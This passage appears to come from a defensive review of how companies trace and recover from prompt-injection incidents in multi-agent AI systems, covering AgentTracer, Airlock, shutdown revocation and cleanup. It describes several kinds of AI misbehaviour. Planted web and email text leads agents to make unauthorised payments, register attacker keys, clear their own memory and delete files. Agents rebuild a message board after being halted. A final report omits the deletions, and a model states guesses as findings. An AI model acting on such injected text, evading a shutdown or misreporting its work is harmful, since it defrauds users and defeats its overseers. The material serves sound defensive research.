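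Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful shutdown are insufficient:

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to cancel the task | A sub-agent or a prepared payment goes ahead |
| The agent's program has ended | That program is no longer running | A queued job or another service continues the work |
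| The authorization server has revoked a token | The server no longer accepts that token | A credential derived from it still works, or a service completes a job it already accepted |

Zhu and Wang propose that every service that can perform a protected action should refuse requests that depend on the revoked authority. In their small test suite, an action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only revoked authority at its source. The action did not take effect in two runs that also blocked it at the service. Their system keeps work that another user has independently authorised. If evidence is missing, it reports the result of the shutdown as "indeterminate", so a timeout never counts as success.

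Stopping the source also doesn't stop other agents that have already used its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a faulty schedule and an assistant used it to control a lamp. If the alarm came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output made no difference to the number of faulty lamp commands, which stayed at 13 per run. Blocking all device commands stopped the faulty commands but also disabled an unrelated automation agent.

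Airlock traced the schedule to the assistant and stopped all 13 commands without affecting the automation agent. Shutting down the planner and assistant together worked just as well after this late alarm, so tracing mainly helps when a company can't tell in advance which agents belong together.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a larger example. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of published accounts, OpenAI had already halted the experiments and wiped the storage that agents were using as a message board, but within two days newly started agents had built another.

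### How AgentTracer walks back to the source

Once an auditor knows which call did the damage, they must find the text that led to it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for doing this. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to a code repository. An instruction planted on the website leads the agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory, while it continues with the user's task.

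An auditor who starts from the cleared memory needs to discover the key in order to revoke it. Following copied values doesn't help, because the call that cleared the memory had no arguments. AgentTracer instead uses the reasoning that the agent wrote before each call. It represents each decision as

r = ⟨S, A, T⟩,

where S is the set of things the agent based the decision on, A is the operation it intended, and T is the set of things it expected to obtain or change. AgentTracer looks for a successful tool call that matches A, and draws lines from S to T only if it finds one. An intention that the agent never carried out therefore can't become part of the attack path.

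The trace has four steps:

1. AgentTracer finds the suspicious call in the log and selects the entries between it and the user's most recent earlier request.
2. It builds the graph of decisions and executed calls.
3. It compares each call's operation, target and conditions with what the request authorised, allowing for ordinary supporting steps such as reading a file before sending it.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls backwards. If the path begins with outside content, it reports that content as the source of an injection and the log line where it entered as the injection point.

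If the path begins anywhere else, AgentTracer does not classify the incident as an injection. It also limits what a document can authorise. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but not add new tasks.

### How well the tracing works

Yao and colleagues sampled 300 logs of successful attacks from each of two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of harmless logs, containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact injection point in 93.3% of the AgentDyn attacks and 95.0% of the InjecAgent attacks. On average, 93.6% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

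The researchers also compared it with seven alternatives on 100 attacks. Two of these, Codex and OpenClaw, are general-purpose agents that read the logs directly. The other five, AgentArmor, ARGUS, AuthGraph, Agent-BOM and NeuroTaint, are published methods for analysing what an agent did.

| Method | Injection point found | Attack calls recovered | Reported calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
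| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

The researchers had to rebuild some of these methods from published descriptions, so the originals might do better. But AgentTracer's lead in finding the injection point is large enough that flaws in the rebuilt versions probably don't explain all of it.

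AgentTracer depends on written reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues advise leaving out of logs. Yao and colleagues did not test AgentTracer on logs without reasoning. In the closest test, they replaced its graph with one that linked calls only in order of time. Accuracy in finding the injection point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. AgentTracer would probably perform substantially worse for a company that keeps no reasoning, but this test doesn't show exactly how much worse.

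In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that began in one session and took effect in another, AgentTracer found the injection point more than 85% of the time. When a path led to a stored note, AgentTracer searched older logs for the call that wrote it and continued from there. Yao and colleagues excluded this result from their formal evaluation because the sample was too small and covered too few situations.

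A more serious gap is that every incident in the main tests was a successful injection, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace a model's own mistake to a harmless email. The researchers checked only part of this risk by running AgentTracer on 100 logs without an attack, where it flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps.

### From the payment back to the email

At the invoice company, AgentTracer could examine the orchestrator's log, but the finance sub-agent's log contains no user request to start from. The auditor first has to follow the delegation records from one agent to the other.

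| Question | Record used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the money? | Bank's payment record | The finance sub-agent's account paid supplier C €4,800 |
| Which call made the payment? | Entry 109 | The sub-agent called the payment tool while serving entry 107 |
| Who gave it the task? | Entry 107 | The orchestrator did, while serving entry 101 |
| What did the user want? | Entry 101 | A summary of the week's invoices |
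| What had the orchestrator read? | List of context texts in entry 107 | The user's message and four emails |
| Where did the supplier and amount come from? | Preserved emails, checked against their hashes | Only supplier C's email contains both |
| Did that email ask for the payment? | Full text of the email | Yes, it presents immediate payment as part of processing the invoice |

The matching name and amount alone are weak evidence, because any invoice from supplier C would contain them. The email also contains a request for an action that the orchestrator then took without the user asking for it, which makes the case much stronger.

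The company can test this explanation by rerunning the session, with and without the email, on a copy of the system that has no access to real money. It needs many reruns because the model's choices vary. If the email causes a payment in 30% of runs, two reruns with the email would produce no payment about half the time, while ten would produce none only 3% of the time. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, ran a test of this kind with two runs per condition. The unwanted action did not recur in either condition, so the test was inconclusive.

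Language models can help read the logs, but they may present guesses as findings. Yun and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 logs in which an agent had cited its sources by labels such as "in-3", but withheld the table linking each label to a record. In 28 cases the model could not identify the cited source without that table, yet it made unsupported claims in 26 of them. It happened to be right in 22, but an investigator with the same evidence could not have told which ones. A simple matching program gave the justified answer every time, correctly reporting when the evidence was insufficient.

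### Attack, error or an odd request

An unwanted payment alone doesn't prove an injection. Yun and colleagues analysed 694 runs of a simulated banking agent and found 23 that broke their authorisation rules. In five of these, the agent had received no attack text.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text asked for an action beyond the user's request, and the agent read it first | The agent took the action before it read the text |
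| User's own odd request | A message from the authenticated user asks for the action | The user's complete messages contain no such request |
| Model error | The action exceeds the request, and nothing the agent read asks for it | In repeated reruns, the action occurs only when one particular outside text is present |
| Misconfigured permission | A setting allows more than the company intended | The setting matches the company's policy |

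A misconfigured permission can accompany any of the other causes. It explains why an action succeeded, but usually not why the agent attempted it. In the morning attack, the orchestrator's task came from the email, and nothing stopped it because the sub-agent had permission to make any payment at any time. A configuration mistake can also cause a false alarm, for example if the software recorded a user's order to pay as permission only to read.

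An unusual request from the user can look like an attack if the auditor reads only the agents' tasks. The company should check the user's exact words and confirm that the message came from that user's session. If the user had written "summarise the invoices and pay supplier C", the morning payment would have been authorised, even if it looked odd beside earlier requests.

Investigators can sometimes rule out explanations one at a time. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research application that produced a false report. The analyst considered a model error, manipulated web pages and a poisoned collection of documents. Using the log, the analyst ruled out the first two but could not find which part of the program had loaded the malicious document. Even after the analyst narrowed the search with the log, there were 1,518 possible function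 calls to inspect.

Their tool, Origin, identified the right call in all eight test incidents. If the program has logged that call's arguments, the company can then find the exact file to remove. Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, so it would not suit an orchestrator that chooses the order itself.

Some cases should remain undecided. A vague request such as "deal with these invoices" may not show whether the user wanted them paid. If two emails asked for the same payment, or if the company had kept only the emails' hashes, the records might not identify the source. Reid and colleagues add that harm can arise from several actions that are each reasonable, with no single decisive step. Yun and colleagues left 277 of their 694 runs unresolved under their authorisation rules.

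An injection may have occurred even if AgentTracer doesn't find one. If the agent acted on a note that a hostile email had planted in an earlier session, the trace would end at the agent's memory. The auditor would need to check the record of who or what wrote the note before calling the payment a model error.

### Cleaning up and restoring service

After finding the email, the company traces forward to everything it influenced. Zhan and colleagues start with a set X₀ of contaminated items. Any other item v is contaminated if it used a contaminated item u after u became contaminated:

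t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

For the invoice company, X₀ contains the email. The summary, the payment task and any note the orchestrator saved are also contaminated, but a session that read the orchestrator's notes before the email arrived is not. The user also read the summary, so the company should recheck any payment the user ordered because of it. Airlock assumes that an agent used everything it received unless the agent declares otherwise, so its list of contaminated items can include harmless work.

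The company should not send another agent with working tools to inspect the email. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test in which one agent read a web page and followed a planted instruction to delete a file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, read the same page and followed the same instruction. The final answer to the user mentioned neither deletion.

The cleanup depends on where the hostile text is. *PropGuard* (2026) recommends discarding a contaminated tool result and calling the tool again only if the task needs it. For poisoned memory, it removes the planted passages before the agent redoes its work. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that clearing a conversation does not undo changes the agent has already made elsewhere. The company still has to try to recover the €4,800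 and correct its payment records.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates part of this work. The agent checks for an incident after each tool call. If it finds one, it repairs the damage, ends the original task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. Detection and repair each succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on three types of agent. However, after an injection the hostile text may still be in the agent's context, so a separate program or a person should direct the repair.

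*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends rebuilding memory and configuration from a protected copy that predates the attack, then replacing credentials and testing the system before restoring network and messaging access in steps. At least one backup should be offline or under separate administration, because an attack may also target the backups. The invoice company could first let the orchestrator read test emails, then real ones, and only later hand over payment tasks that the user must confirm. The finance sub-agent should get its payment credential back last, with a limit on what it can pay in each task.
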